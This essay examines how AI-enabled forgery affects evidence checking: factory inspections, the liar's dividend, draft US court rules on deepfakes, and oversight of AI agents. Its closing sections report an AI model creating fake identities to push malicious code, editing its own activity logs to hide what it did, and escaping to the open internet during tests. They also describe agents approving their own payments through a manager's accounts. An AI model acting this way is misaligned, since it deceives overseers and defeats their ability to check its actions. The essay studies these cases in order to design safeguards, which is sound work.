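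These counts don't show which method catches more violations. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories, 100 of which break the rules. It can review the records of 500 factories remotely, with a 20% chance of catching each rule-breaker, or visit 100 factories, with a 90% chance. If it picks factories at random, the remote reviews will on average cover 50 rule-breakers and catch 10, while the visits will cover 10 and catch nine. A visit is much more likely to catch a rule-breaker, but the remote reviews catch slightly more in total because they cover five times as many factories.

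Remote reviews catch fewer rule-breakers than visits if their detection rate falls below 18%, and at 10% they catch only five. The totals also don't show which kinds of rule-breaker are caught. Suppose half of the rule-breakers are careless and leave the evidence in their records, while the other half forge their records. If remote reviews catch 40% of the careless factories and none of the forgers, they still catch 20% overall, but all 10 of those factories are careless. The nine caught by visits would include four or five forgers. If AI then makes forgery so easy that half of the careless factories start doing it, remote reviews catch five rule-breakers instead of 10, while visits still catch nine.

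A regulator could measure its own detection rates by checking the same factories both remotely and in person, but this takes a lot of visits. One hundred visits would find only about nine rule-breakers, and a remote review that catches 20% of rule-breakers on average has a 13% chance of missing all nine.

In-person inspections can also be manipulated, since a factory that knows the date can tidy up and an interpreter on its payroll can soften the answers. GAO reports that the FDA has been piloting unannounced foreign inspections and independent interpreters. The FDA still uses inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusts, so one inspector's trip can serve two agencies. Some records can be checked without travel. For example, an auditor who doubts a company's bank statement can ask the bank for the balance.

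### The liar's dividend

People who make no fakes can still benefit from them by dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage the legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend. If a factory owner's own video shows a blocked fire exit, the owner can claim that somebody generated it, which is more plausible now that anyone could have.

The largest experiments on this are about politicians. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed over 15,000 American adults reports or videos of real political scandals. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. Some statements stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and others blamed the politician's opponents.

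When the evidence was a written report, the two types of denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, compared with no response. Even supporters of the opposing party became more favourable to the politician. In the experiment that asked about belief most clearly, 44% of participants who saw no response thought the politician had made the offensive remark, compared with about 35% of those who read a denial. When the evidence was video, the denials made no clear difference in three out of four tests. The exception was a denial that blamed opponents, tested just after the 2022 elections. Trust in the media generally did not fall.

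Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians could benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine that someone on social media had alleged the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability, on average, more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

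But an apology admits the offence, so part of that gap may exist because confessing hurt the politician. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent for comparison. Grohmann and colleagues also attribute only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points) to participants thinking that the clip was fake. Their experiment is decent evidence that lying works better than apologizing, but weaker evidence that people have stopped believing video.

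The liar's dividend is therefore best established for text, which most desk reviews rely on. An inspector who has visited the factory can testify about the blocked exit, and the owner can't dismiss that testimony as a deepfake but can still accuse the inspector of lying. It is unclear how far experiments on voters apply to officials, who have more time and can ask for more evidence.

### What American courts have proposed

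False claims that evidence is fake seem to have reached the courts before deepfakes did in any number. Starling Lab (2026) says very few deepfakes have turned up as evidence, but parties have begun to claim, without support, that damaging evidence is fake. Tesla's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to dismiss a video this way in a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. It might, for example, force prosecutors to spend months on expert analysis.

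The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to US federal court rules, has drafted two responses. The first, Rule 707, covers evidence that is acknowledged to come from AI, such as a facial recognition match, when no expert witness presents it. The party offering it would have to show that the method was reliable, ordinarily by calling an expert.

The second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected deepfakes. A party offering a video now needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Under the draft, an opponent who alleges a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the video. The party offering it would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognized the scene would not normally be enough to do this, because a good fake could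 fool the witness.

The first step matters because defendants lose nothing by claiming a video is fake. Suppose 1,000 defendants face incriminating videos, 20 of which are fake. If a bare denial triggered an inquiry, all 1,000 would have a reason to deny, and only 2% of the disputed videos would be fake. Now suppose the court asks for evidence, such as phone records that place the defendant elsewhere. If 16 of the 20 defendants facing fakes can produce some, and so can 5% of the others, the court holds 65 inquiries, and about a quarter of them involve a fake. But the other four defendants facing fakes get no inquiry, perhaps because they can't afford an expert.

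Neither draft is close to becoming law. In June 2026 the body above the committee sent Rule 707 and the deepfake question back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee is waiting on deepfakes mainly because courts have seen so few. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge, a count that leaves out any fake nobody questioned.

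Judges might well miss some fakes. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, sound clips and texts into real and AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance. Other experiments with voices and video have found people somewhat better than chance, so the exact score probably depends on the items. More worryingly, legal training made no difference, and people were most confident about the kind of media they judged worst. They also tended to dismiss genuine video as fake, which helps anyone seeking a liar's dividend by claiming that real evidence was fabricated.

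Wang and colleagues propose an inquiry whenever the opponent has a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI. This standard sounds easier to meet than the committee's test. It would help some of the four people in the example, but it would also lead to more inquiries into genuine videos.

Courts don't need a new rule to reject unsupported claims that a video is fake. In *State v. Amyda*, a man accused of sexual abuse argued that a video of the crime might be a deepfake. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction, according to Brown's *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026). Police never found the device that made the recording, but the victim had identified her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and the defendant offered no evidence that anyone had altered this particular video. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says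 About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarizes similar guidance for Canadian judges, which advises them neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration.

Juries may also come to doubt everything they see. The Advisory Committee thinks judges can already deal with this by excluding general demonstrations of how easy it is to make a fake, and by stopping lawyers from claiming without any basis that a video is fabricated. These measures would not remove doubts that jurors already had when they arrived in court.

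The drafts cover exhibits and don't address whether witnesses may testify by video. Bringing a witness to court removes any doubt about whose face is on the screen, but the experiments on lie detection suggest that it won't help jurors much in judging whether the witness is honest. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the federal judiciary's policymaking body cited deepfakes in opposing two bills that would allow cameras in federal courtrooms. If the bills fail, people who want to watch a federal trial will usually still have to go to the courthouse.

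Physical access to the original evidence may be more useful than a meeting. In *AI deepfakes are testing HR's ability to spot fake evidence* (Dunham, 2026), the employment lawyer Tracey Diamond says an employer investigating a harassing text message should check both people's phones, including deleted files. A forger can easily fake a screenshot but would have to plant a matching message on the other person's phone to pass this check. Diamond has dealt with one case of falsified messages but says such cases are still uncommon.

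### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone, often works through that person's accounts. If an agent can use a manager's e-mail and payment accounts, it can request a payment by e-mail and then approve it in the payment account. The payment log will list the manager as the approver, even if the manager didn't know about the payment.

An approval is a check on an agent only if it comes from an identified person whom others can question and hold responsible, and through a step the agent can't perform. Requiring three supporters for every change to a software project isn't enough, because one agent may run all three accounts. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. A blog post on the case, *Mythos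 Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code*, advises projects not to treat an account's age or apparent supporters as proof of identity, and to prefer secure sign-in tied to a verified person.

A physical security key is a small device that signs a request only when someone touches it, which helps because software can't. Some keys also require a PIN or a fingerprint. A manager can use the key from anywhere, so for most approvals, AI agents make it more valuable to have a human at the device but don't raise the premium on meeting that human.

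A manager's touch on the key also doesn't always prove that they agreed to what it signed. If the agent controls the screen, it may display an invoice for $500 while the key signs a transfer of $50,000. The manager needs to see the amount and recipient on a separate device that the agent can't change.

People also stop reading approval requests when software sends too many. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Checking each one for a minute would take a person more than 16 hours. If only the 10 actions that move money, delete data or grant new access need approval, that person can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours. As with factory visits, a few thorough checks replace many weak ones, but the agent may do harm through the 990 unchecked actions.

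For a few decisions, it may be worth having two people check the request together, in one room, on a computer the agent can't reach. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to widen an agent's access is harmful and would cost the firm $5 million. If the joint check catches 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests than a key press alone, it is worth $1,000 per request. For a $500 invoice with the same risk, it would be worth 10 cents.

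### Judging the agent itself

Meeting the manager in person shows who approved the agent's work, but nobody can meet the agent, so people have to judge its conduct from digital records, which are hard to check by hand. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic searched its other transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do it instead.

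The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a review that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The review also relies on one Claude model to evaluate others. Having people read a random sample of transcripts would be a useful check, though it would probably miss very rare misconduct.

Records can mislead. When someone challenged Mythos 5 during the institute's test, it edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American. A firm can guard against this by storing logs where the agent can read but not change them. It is harder to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its actions. The Record notes that Anthropic's own research has found that such reasoning is often inaccurate. In the institute's test, the smaller model that summarizes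 Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused at one point to continue, saying that it would not help with plans for social engineering, so anyone relying on the summary would have missed the reasoning they most needed to see.

Inspectors could visit the data centre, but they couldn't learn what a model did earlier by looking at the servers. They would still have to read the logs. During the visit, they could find out who has access to the machine that stores those logs and whether the agent's own computer can write to it.
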